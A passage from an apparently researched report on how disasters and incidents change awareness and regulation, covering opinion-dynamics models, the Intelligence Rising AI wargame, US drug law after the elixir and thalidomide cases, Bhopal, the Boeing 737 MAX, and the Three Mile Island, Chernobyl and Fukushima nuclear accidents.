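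The half-life of 6.6 months describes only the slower, later part of the decline. Public awareness still drops by almost half in the first two months, and a poll would show the same quick decline whether or not the public had contact with the other groups. But after a year, public awareness is about 1.3 with that contact, compared with 0.14 without it.

The lasting effect also depends on who hears about the incident first. If the incident had raised company awareness to 10 and left governments and the public at 0, all three groups would be at about 0.6 after a year, less than half the level after a public alarm. In this example companies pass on little of their concern, so an incident that stays inside the industry has a smaller lasting effect on awareness.

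Changing the weight of G in the public's equation from 0.1 to −0.1 adds the reassurance effect. The largest eigenvalue falls to about 0.773 and the half-life to about 2.7 months. Governments also lose interest sooner, because a calmer public puts less pressure on them. Their awareness in month 6 is 1.83 instead of 2.34. Whether this is bad depends on what the government has done. If it passed a law that works, people have less reason to worry. If it only announced an inquiry, awareness has fallen without any reduction in the danger.

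An eigenvalue of exactly 1 would mean that awareness never faded. For example, if each group kept an extra 0.1 of its own awareness every month, all three would settle at 4.5. With an eigenvalue above 1, awareness would grow every month without any new incident. That could happen for a while in a panic, but it could not last, because people's attention is limited.

The example leaves out thresholds. A real government may do nothing until public worry reaches some level and then pass a law that lasts for decades, whereas in the example twice as much worry always has twice the effect. It also leaves out elections, which might make politicians much more sensitive to the public in some months than in others. Each group has only one score, so a public that is half terrified and half indifferent looks the same as one in which everybody is mildly concerned.

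### Models of safety in organisations

Researchers have built more detailed models of how concern rises and falls inside a single organisation. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues modelled safety at NASA in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005). They used system dynamics, which simulates feedback loops over time. In their simplest model, successful launches led managers to expect more launches, which put pressure on the schedule. Fixing problems made people complacent, and budget cuts reduced safety work further. Because an accident might not happen for years, the cuts seemed harmless, so managers made more of them and risk gradually rose unnoticed. Dulac and colleagues concluded that an organisation should examine its safety most carefully when it seems to be doing very well.

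They then used a larger model to study a new safety authority at NASA that was meant to be independent of budget and schedule pressure. They ran it 200 times, varying the settings by up to 30% either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though its effectiveness slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the other runs, it soon lost its credibility and accidents became frequent. The accidents made NASA treat safety as urgent and spend more on it, but by then the authority had lost too much standing to make use of the money. The three-group example stops at awareness, so it cannot show that an organisation can become fully aware of a danger after it has lost the people or the trust it needs to deal with it.

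In Cooke's simulation of how organisations forget, workers and managers learn lessons from incidents, and those lessons fade unless new incidents refresh them. In one run, the safety record looked perfect for 50 weeks because there were no incidents, but the lessons faded and the potential severity of the next incident rose steeply. After that, one incident a week was enough to restore the lessons and reduce the potential severity.

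Cooke applied the model to the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992. When the simulated mine had no system for learning from incidents, its losses fell at first, which convinced managers that conditions were improving. They concentrated on production, incidents became more frequent, and an explosion became inevitable. With a learning system, losses fell and stayed low. *Learning from incidents: from normal accidents to high reliability* (Cooke and Rohleder, 2006) builds on this work and proposes that organisations use small incidents to combat complacency before a disaster happens.

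These models are better at explaining a mechanism than at proving that it operates. Cooke built the fading of lessons into the equations, so the simulation was bound to show that quiet periods are dangerous. Dulac and colleagues relied on interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience of NASA, so their model should reproduce what those sources already described. Cooke also assumed that an organisation could investigate any number of incidents, whereas in the NASA model, investigators with too many cases cut corners, their corrections got worse, and the backlog grew. A run of AI incidents might therefore teach a company a great deal or overwhelm its safety staff.

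### Models of climate and public opinion

Climate researchers have gone further in linking events to opinion and policy. *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage, Gross and colleagues, 2018) combines a climate model with a model of how people respond to the risks they perceive. In the combined model, extreme weather could raise perceived risk and lead people to change their behaviour, which then affected emissions. The climate model alone projected 4.9 °C of warming by 2100, while the combined model projected between 3.4 and 6.2 °C. The mathematical shape of people's response to extreme events was among the strongest influences on the result. Models of AI incidents may be as sensitive to the shape of that response, and nobody has measured whether the tenth incident adds as much concern as the first.

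Moore and colleagues' model addresses two omissions in the three-group example. It divides the public into supporters of climate policy, opponents and neutral people, and its status quo bias works as a threshold. People in the model may also get used to warming, because they compare the weather only with the past eight years, and may give more weight to whatever fits their existing opinion. When both tendencies were strong, making people more responsive to the weather produced *more* opponents of climate policy by 2050. People who had grown used to warmth found occasional cold spells unusual, and opponents took the cold spells as proof that they had been right.

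Something similar could happen with AI. People who compare this year's incidents only with last year's may come to see a high number as normal. Those who already think the danger is exaggerated may treat each month with few incidents as evidence that they are right.

To find realistic settings, Moore and colleagues compared the model with public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020. In the settings that fit best, people moved slowly between the three opinion groups, and their own experience of the climate played only a small part. The team then ran the model 100,000 times up to 2100. In just over 5% of the runs, strong climate policy came decades late. In those runs, the public tended to be slow to change its mind and the political system slow to respond to public opinion.

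*Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) describes a simpler mechanism, in which extreme weather makes people who favour climate action speak up more often, even if it persuades no one. This effect fades with time. An AI incident might work the same way, by giving people who were already worried a reason to speak and an audience that will listen for a few weeks.

The comparison with AI has limits. Moore and colleagues studied unusual temperatures, not sudden disasters. Their model has no separate companies, and represents lobbying by making later policy changes easier or harder. The climate responds slowly to human action, so greater concern this year has almost no effect on next year's storms. But an AI company that becomes more careful can reduce incidents within months, which would leave fewer events to keep the public and governments concerned.

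### What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games are another way to study these interactions, using human players instead of equations. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, usually from the United States and China, as they compete to build AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, which represents two years, a team can take only two policy actions, some of them in secret, and separately chooses which AI research to pursue. New AI products create problems that players can try to solve.

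*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Governments in the games usually reacted to problems that AI products had already caused. Some government players were still working on misinformation when companies were already trying to automate large parts of the economy. AI decided American presidential elections in only a few games, and only near the end. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns.

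In the games, company teams spent much time telling governments, including foreign ones, how important AI safety was, but often gave it a low priority in their own research. Companies that were close to the most advanced kind of AI tended to ignore safety until the last moment or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. The facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice of delaying the release of that AI in almost every game, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, but this did not guarantee a good outcome.

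The slowness of governments in the games is weak evidence because the designers built it into the rules. They wanted companies to race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early. The facilitators also helped to design the game, decided what happened when players tried something new, and then wrote the paper. Because they filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, much of the rest came from memory, and dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones. They had also compared notes for years, so their agreement does not count as three independent observations.

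The finding that teams refused to delay is a little more convincing, because the facilitators are less likely to misremember something that never happened in 43 games than something that happened "often". The players also knew more about AI than most people, and many worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so they might be expected to be more careful than the average executive. But teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, when waiting meant giving up any chance of releasing it, whereas a real company could still release its product later.

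## How did disasters change the rules for medicines, chemicals and aircraft?

Past disasters show which rules people adopted in response to alarm, while models and games can only suggest how that might happen. The standard examples come from American drug law, because two of its most important statutes followed notorious drug disasters.

### The elixir deaths and the 1938 drug law

In 1933 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still enforcing a 1906 law that let it act against companies selling adulterated or falsely labelled medicines, but only once the medicines were on the market. Rexford Tugwell, a senior official at the Department of Agriculture, got President Roosevelt's permission to replace the law, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill that June.

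Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* calls the next five years "a campaign of attrition". Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. Apple growers feared stricter limits on the lead and arsenic that pesticide sprays left on fruit. Most newspapers ignored the bill, which would have regulated the drug advertising they earned money from. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

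The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying Congress, so it assembled an exhibit of useless and dangerous products that became known as the Chamber of Horrors. A book of the same name helped win over women's groups. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018) describes these groups as critical to the bill's consumer protections. Cavers, who had helped to draft the bill and admitted he was biased, recalled little doubt that some law would pass. The bill's opponents mainly wanted a law weak enough for them to tolerate but that the public would accept as adequate.

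In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that cured streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments. The law required no safety tests. Cavers put the deaths from the mixture at 73 or more, while *Elixirs, diluents* (1995) gives 105.

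The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and the authorities recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The FDA's only legal ground for seizing the product was its name, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to seize it.

The bill before Congress would have given the FDA stronger legal grounds to seize the elixir, but Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if the bill had been law. Senator Copeland therefore introduced a separate measure to stop companies from selling a new drug until the government had reviewed its safety. Congress added a similar clause to the main bill, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938.

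Lobbying continued after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which in most cases could only order a false advertiser to stop. On 1 June the House passed a version of the bill, backed by the apple growers, that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture wrote that keeping the old law would be better. House and Senate negotiators then weakened that provision. The final act did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked.

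### Did public outrage produce the law?

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin use the 1938 act to examine what they call the tragedy narrative of regulation. In this narrative, a dramatic event shows the public what is wrong with an unregulated market, and the outcry pushes politicians to act.

There is little sign of a public outcry in 1938, when Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Cavers wrote that the general public knew little or nothing of what was happening in Congress. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to ask the FDA what had happened to the bill.

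In his later history of the FDA, Carpenter gives most of the credit to the agency and its allies in Congress. According to a review of the book in Asterisk, the elixir deaths received limited news coverage because most of the victims were African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture highlighted the death of a young white girl. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, also used the disaster to argue for a stronger law, pointing out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years.

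The elixir disaster was more than a pretext for giving the FDA the power to approve drugs. Asterisk describes the agency as already seeking that power before 1937. But Cavers, who was in the drafting group, reports that the group's task was to improve a system that policed products after they went on sale, and he doubted that Congress would have accepted licensing. The drug-approval clause entered the legislation only after people had died. The disaster seems to have affected the law's contents more than whether it passed.

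A much larger poisoning a few years earlier had left drug policy unchanged, even though government scientists identified the chemical that caused it. In 1930, bootleggers added an industrial chemical to a ginger extract that poor Americans drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, and it paralysed tens of thousands of people (Wilcox, 2008, *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*). The two businessmen responsible initially received only fines and probation.

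Wilcox attributes this to a lack of political will, since neighbours and even some victims thought the drinkers were themselves to blame. Nobody could blame a child who had taken medicine for a sore throat. The timing was also worse, because Tugwell's campaign to replace the 1906 law did not begin until three years later.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The second major change to American drug law began as an attempt to make medicines cheaper. Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry from 1959 and proposed a bill to increase competition. The bill did not get enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

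Companies in 46 countries sold thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, and its sale ended in November 1961. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had declined to approve it, so for Americans thalidomide was closer to a near miss than to the disaster Europe suffered.

The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, while Kefauver's bill was in trouble. According to Asterisk, Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October Congress had passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments.

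Congress removed most of the measures on prices. Companies now had to prove that a new drug worked, and the FDA gained more control over trials on people. But thalidomide did work. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* calls it a very effective sedative that also relieved nausea. Its problem was safety, and the FDA had already been able to reject unsafe drugs since 1938.

The new rules on drug trials addressed the harm from thalidomide more directly. Until 1962, companies could freely distribute experimental drugs to qualified investigators as long as the drugs were labelled as experimental. Some American patients received thalidomide this way, even though the FDA never approved it.

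Britain, where the drug had been on general sale, responded by improving its monitoring of harm. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* describes how the government created a committee on drug safety and a "yellow card" system for reporting suspected side effects. The United States responded to the same birth defects by demanding proof that drugs worked. The bill that Kefauver already had in Congress probably explains much of the difference.

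A law can be useful even if it does not match the event that made it possible. The FDA used its new powers to remove ineffective drugs and to promote the use of randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments at random. Critics blamed the same powers for a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europeans before Americans.

A rule written after one disaster may also do little to prevent the next. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress adopted animal testing in haste in 1938 and committed drug development to tests that predict human reactions poorly. It notes that thalidomide causes no birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice. But Ballentine points out that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was deadly.

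The rules also don't protect people everywhere. *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* reports that more than 300 children died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in 2022 in poisonings associated with cough syrups. The syrups contained high levels of diethylene glycol, the solvent in the 1937 elixir, and a related chemical.

### Bhopal, the right to know and Responsible Care

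On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American parent company made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a different chemical leaked from that plant and sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it harder to dismiss Bhopal as something that could only happen abroad.

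American unions and environmental groups had already persuaded some states and cities to pass "right-to-know" laws, which made companies disclose the dangerous chemicals they used. In October 1986 Congress passed a national version, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required local planning for chemical emergencies and made companies report the hazardous chemicals they stored. Many manufacturers also had to report how much of each toxic chemical they released every year, and the government published the figures.

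Those annual reports had little to do with a sudden leak like the one at Bhopal. The act also set no limits on emissions and did not require companies to make leaks less likely. Congress added duties to prevent accidents when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990.

The industry's main response was Responsible Care, a programme the Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could lose its reputation because of a careless one.

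The association made every member adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. Members had to assess their accident risks, write emergency plans and train their staff, but Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that the codes did not require any particular level of safety. Members graded their own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

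King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested Responsible Care with the emissions figures that the right-to-know law had made public. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies took part in the programme.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple total would treat every pound of pollution alike. A pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

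In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their part of the industry. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, although that estimate came only from companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed improvement down.

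The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

They blamed the results on the lack of penalties. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members, and membership could make them look responsible without much effort. However, the figures covered emissions, not accidents, which are too rare to compare in this way, so the study cannot show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely.

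The association later replaced the codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, as the Duke Chronicle (2002) reported. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in improving the programme. King and Lenox could do the study only because the law required members and non-members to report the same things. Testing the voluntary safety promises of AI companies will require comparable figures from all of them, including those that made no promises.

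### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Congress had been loosening the rules for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve new designs, but it had long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. On 5 October 2018, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more of this work.

Twenty-four days later, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single faulty sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond to such a failure, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the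 fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and Indonesia soon followed. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for grounding the plane. Canada grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights were similar. The United States grounded it a few hours later.

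The order of the groundings probably reflects how much proof each regulator wanted before it acted, since China had no obvious advantage over the FAA in technical knowledge of the aircraft. The FAA had also approved the design, so a grounding would raise doubts about its own work.

Victims' families pressed for reform, and a House committee investigated for 18 months. The resulting Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020 as part of a spending bill. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who put improper pressure on those employees. But the FAA could still delegate work to them, and the act dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs rather than how factories build planes.

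Congress relaxed one of the act's requirements within two years. The act required new airliners that the FAA had not approved by the end of 2022 to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seat beside the hole was empty. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the plane had flown without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without refitting the bolts, and nobody had recorded the work.

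This time the FAA grounded 171 planes with the same kind of plug the day after the accident, even though no one had died, and it soon stopped Boeing from increasing production. The FAA was responding to danger much faster, but its routine oversight had not improved enough. In 2025 the Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause.

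The door plug failure had nothing to do with MCAS, which has not caused another crash, but Boeing's wider safety problems had persisted. An expert panel required by the 2020 act began studying the company in 2023, and in February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Under the act, the FAA also had to require manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing risks, but it did not complete that rule until April 2024.

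### What recurs, and what the famous cases leave out

In both drug cases and the chemical case, someone had written a proposal before the disaster, which saved time but also influenced what the new law contained. Because these proposals were ready, Congress responded to birth defects by requiring evidence that drugs worked, and to a gas leak by requiring annual reports on routine pollution. When the MAX crashes happened, existing law took the opposite approach to the one Congress later adopted, and Congress took 21 months after the second crash to enact a new law.

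Investigators could also identify the cause in each case: a solvent, a sedative, a gas or a piece of software. That made it difficult for a company to blame bad luck. But the ginger poisoning had a clear cause too, so that alone is not enough to change the rules.

It also mattered that agencies already had some power to act. The FDA recovered the elixir under the old law, and according to Asterisk, Carpenter thinks this competence helped persuade Congress to trust the agency with more power. Aviation regulators could ground a plane within days. If no agency is responsible for a technology, a legislature may have to create one first, which gives opponents more time and more to object to.

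These cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for the laws that followed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 disasters lead to a new law. If 8 of those 10 have a clear cause, and so do 72 of the other 90, then a clear cause makes no difference, because the share is 80% in both groups. A historian who looked only at the 10 might conclude that a clear cause helps, and would have no way of noticing the mistake. Checking whether ready proposals, clear causes and capable agencies make a difference requires a list of disasters that includes forgotten ones.

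## What did nuclear accidents change in industry, law and public opinion?

Nuclear power allows a closer comparison because the same industry had three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the response was different each time. Historians and pollsters also recorded what companies, governments and the public did after each one.

### Three Mile Island

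Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The control room had no clear display of the water level around the fuel, and the operators worried about having too much water when they had too little. About half of the reactor's core melted. Strong evidence that any of it had melted emerged only in 1985, according to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004).

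The accident at Three Mile Island released little dangerous radiation. Federal experts calculated that nobody outside the plant received as much as 100 millirems, when the yearly limit for the public was 500. They expected about one extra cancer death among people living within 50 miles. Most later studies found no rise in cancer attributable to the radiation, although a team at the University of North Carolina disputed this in 1997.

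People were alarmed largely because they saw experts struggle. For several days, specialists at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. It could not have exploded, because it contained no free oxygen. About 140,000 people left the area of their own accord, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy. They fled partly because of this mistaken fear, and nobody yet knew that a meltdown had already happened. Walker thinks officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known. The accident had high signal value because it suggested that the people in charge did not understand their own technology.

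Polls from the following days show a fall in support for nuclear power, but they disagree about its size.

| Question | Before the accident | April 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*–CBS: build more nuclear plants? | 69% for, 21% against (July 1977) | 46% for, 41% against |
| *New York Times*–CBS: build one in your community? | 55% for, 33% against (July 1977) | 38% for, 56% against |
| Harris: build more nuclear plants in the United States? | 57% for (October 1978) | 52% for, 42% against |

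Support for building more plants fell by 23 percentage points in the *New York Times* and CBS poll and by 5 in the other. Differences in wording and starting dates may each explain part of the gap. The *New York Times* and CBS had last asked 21 months before the accident, so their figure may include a decline that was already under way. Still, 65% of people in a Gallup poll that April opposed closing every working reactor.

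Local people's trust in the authorities fell later than their support for nuclear power. In early April 1979, students and staff at a nearby college telephoned 375 people living within 15 miles of the Three Mile Island plant, and 69% approved of how the government had managed the emergency. By the following March, only 32% of local residents approved. Between the two polls, Congress had released transcripts of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's private meetings, which showed how confused the regulator had been, and two official inquiries had criticised it harshly. The company that ran the plant also wanted to release radioactive gas from the damaged building. The inquiries helped the government learn from the accident, but probably also gave residents new reasons to distrust it.

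### What the regulator changed

President Carter promised an independent inquiry eight days after the Three Mile Island accident and chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to lead it. The White House avoided appointing anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the accident would have been minor if people had not made mistakes. It blamed shallow training, confusing control rooms and a "mindset" in which everybody focused on the safety of equipment and thought too little about the people using it.

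The industry could have learned the same lesson from a near miss before Three Mile Island. In 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, had a similar failure, but an operator stopped the leak by closing another valve. Neither Babcock and Wilcox nor the NRC took effective action to warn other plants. The Kemeny Commission thought that such a warning could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

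The NRC stopped issuing licences while it decided what to change. It installed direct telephone lines between power plants and its headquarters, set up an office to study problems at working reactors, sped up a programme to station inspectors at every plant, and tightened the licensing requirements for senior operators. From August 1980 it required a satisfactory emergency plan before it would license a new plant to operate.

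The regulator made most of these changes with powers it already had, which helps explain why they came quickly. Bigger proposals failed. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but the White House opposed this and reported that key members of Congress did too. A proposal to recommend halting new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority on the commission.

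### Why nuclear companies policed one another

Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives of America's nuclear electricity companies formed a committee to coordinate their response. The committee soon created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets operating standards for nuclear plants and inspects the plants. INPO began work in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million from the companies.

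The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why plant owners paid for the organization. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes from the book what Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Because the United States could make electricity in other ways, one more serious accident might have led the country to close every nuclear plant, however well its owner ran it.

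A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose there are 50 plants, each with a different owner and a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year. Each owner then faces a 4.8% chance of at least one accident at the other 49 plants. If any accident would close the whole industry, halving the risk at those plants would almost halve an owner's risk of closure, while halving the risk at its own plant would barely change it. An owner should therefore be willing to pay for inspections at other plants and to accept inspectors at its own.

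Taylor and Wolak argue that banks lack this motive. People may be furious with banks after a financial crisis, but they still think the economy needs them. Nuclear companies also had less to gain than banks from taking risks, because regulators controlled their revenue.

INPO inspects each site about every two years, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Each company's chief executive receives the results in person, and the plant's score affects what it pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with particular safety problems. Walker quotes a scholar who called INPO's approach "management by embarrassment".

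Embarrassment worked partly because the government could close plants. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for two years after finding that operators routinely slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to replace the chief executive, and it did. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had neither outside inspectors nor a regulator that could close a plant for poor management.

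The executives also hoped that INPO would keep the NRC out of their management decisions. This resembles using voluntary rules to head off a law, except that INPO kept working after the threat faded.

American plants did improve. Their average capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year, rose from between 50% and 60% in the 1970s to about 70% a decade later and almost 91% in 2010. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses fell. But INPO covered every nuclear plant in the country, so unlike with Responsible Care, there were no plants outside the scheme to compare with. The NRC was also tightening its own rules at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO produced.

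### Did the accident end reactor building in America?

The American nuclear industry was in trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe stopped its growth. American companies had ordered 231 reactors by the end of 1974 and ordered only 15 after that. About 40% of all cancelled American reactors were cancelled before 1979, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a post by Koomey and Nate Hultman. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

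The main reason was probably that the country's demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected. It grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil crises of the 1970s. Electricity companies normally kept 15% to 20% more capacity than they needed at the busiest time, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30% to 41% more. Interest rates also peaked at around 20% soon after the accident, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that might take a decade to build.

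Koomey accepts that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, but thinks the other causes together mattered more. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident of their own. Hultman and Koomey (2013) later repeated the argument, warning against attributing changes in support for nuclear power to prominent accidents.

The dates show that the decline began before the accident, but they cannot show how many of the remaining 60% of cancellations would have happened without it. An accident may also be more likely to ruin an industry that is already in difficulty.

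### Chernobyl and the two treaties

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a safety test. Explosions blew the roof off the building, which had no strong outer shell to hold in the radiation. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers died soon afterwards. AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths, though other researchers dispute this figure. The plant released about 7 million curies of radioactive iodine, compared with less than 20 at Three Mile Island.

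The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Several European governments ordered farmers to destroy milk, meat or crops. Within five months, countries had negotiated two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. One requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help.

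Three Mile Island led to no treaty. Its radiation stayed local, and the United States could correct its own training and emergency plans. The main international result was a system of safety reviews that the IAEA launched in 1982 and carried out only when a country asked for one. After Chernobyl, other governments could point to a specific gap in international law, since the Soviet Union had not been obliged to warn its neighbours.

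They also had the IAEA, which employed both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty to fill the gap. The Soviet Union was already a member. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the West might each have distrusted a conference called by the other. For comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its supporters used unusually quick procedures. According to The Option Space, five conditions favour international agreement, including harm across borders and a prepared institution.

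Both treaties were adopted quickly, but they cover only what countries do after an accident. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994.

Nuclear operators also responded to Chernobyl by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its members inspect each other's plants and share performance data, practices copied from INPO, the American industry body created after Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island therefore contributed to international safety, but only after Chernobyl gave other countries a reason to adopt the American model.

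The public reaction also spread to other countries. A referendum led Italy to close all of its nuclear plants. In an American poll in May 1986, 78% of people opposed building more reactors, although American reactors had a different design and most had strong containment buildings. But 54% opposed shutting down the reactors already running, while 41% supported it.

### Fukushima and the return of support

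On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its reactors overheated, and hydrogen explosions followed. One model predicts about 130 extra deaths from cancer, probably too few for researchers to detect. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had, but this time IAEA members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. The main harm was in Japan, and the treaties on warning and assistance already existed, so governments had no equally obvious gap to fill.

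Countries drew different conclusions from the 2011 Fukushima accident. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only months before the accident. Merkel suspended the oldest reactors within days of it, and that summer parliament voted to close all of them. The last three shut in April 2023. Japan shut down its reactors and later reopened some. Britain and France kept their nuclear programmes. In 2012, less than a year after the accident, the United States approved its first new reactors since Three Mile Island.

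The accident itself cannot explain these differences, because all these governments learned about it at the same time. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a plan to close its reactors. Governments without either could more easily treat a disaster on another continent as a reason for safety checks.

Public opinion varied as well. WIN-Gallup International, a polling network unrelated to the American company Gallup, surveyed more than 34,000 people in 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. It asked what they thought of nuclear power and what they had thought of it before the earthquake. Across the 47 countries, support fell from 57% to 49%, while opposition rose from 32% to 43%. In Japan, support fell much further, from 62% to 39%.

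Because the earlier figures depend on memory, this design may understate the change. Someone who had just turned against nuclear power might claim to have doubted it all along. A panel study avoids this problem by questioning the same people before and after an event, but only if researchers happen to have started it in time.

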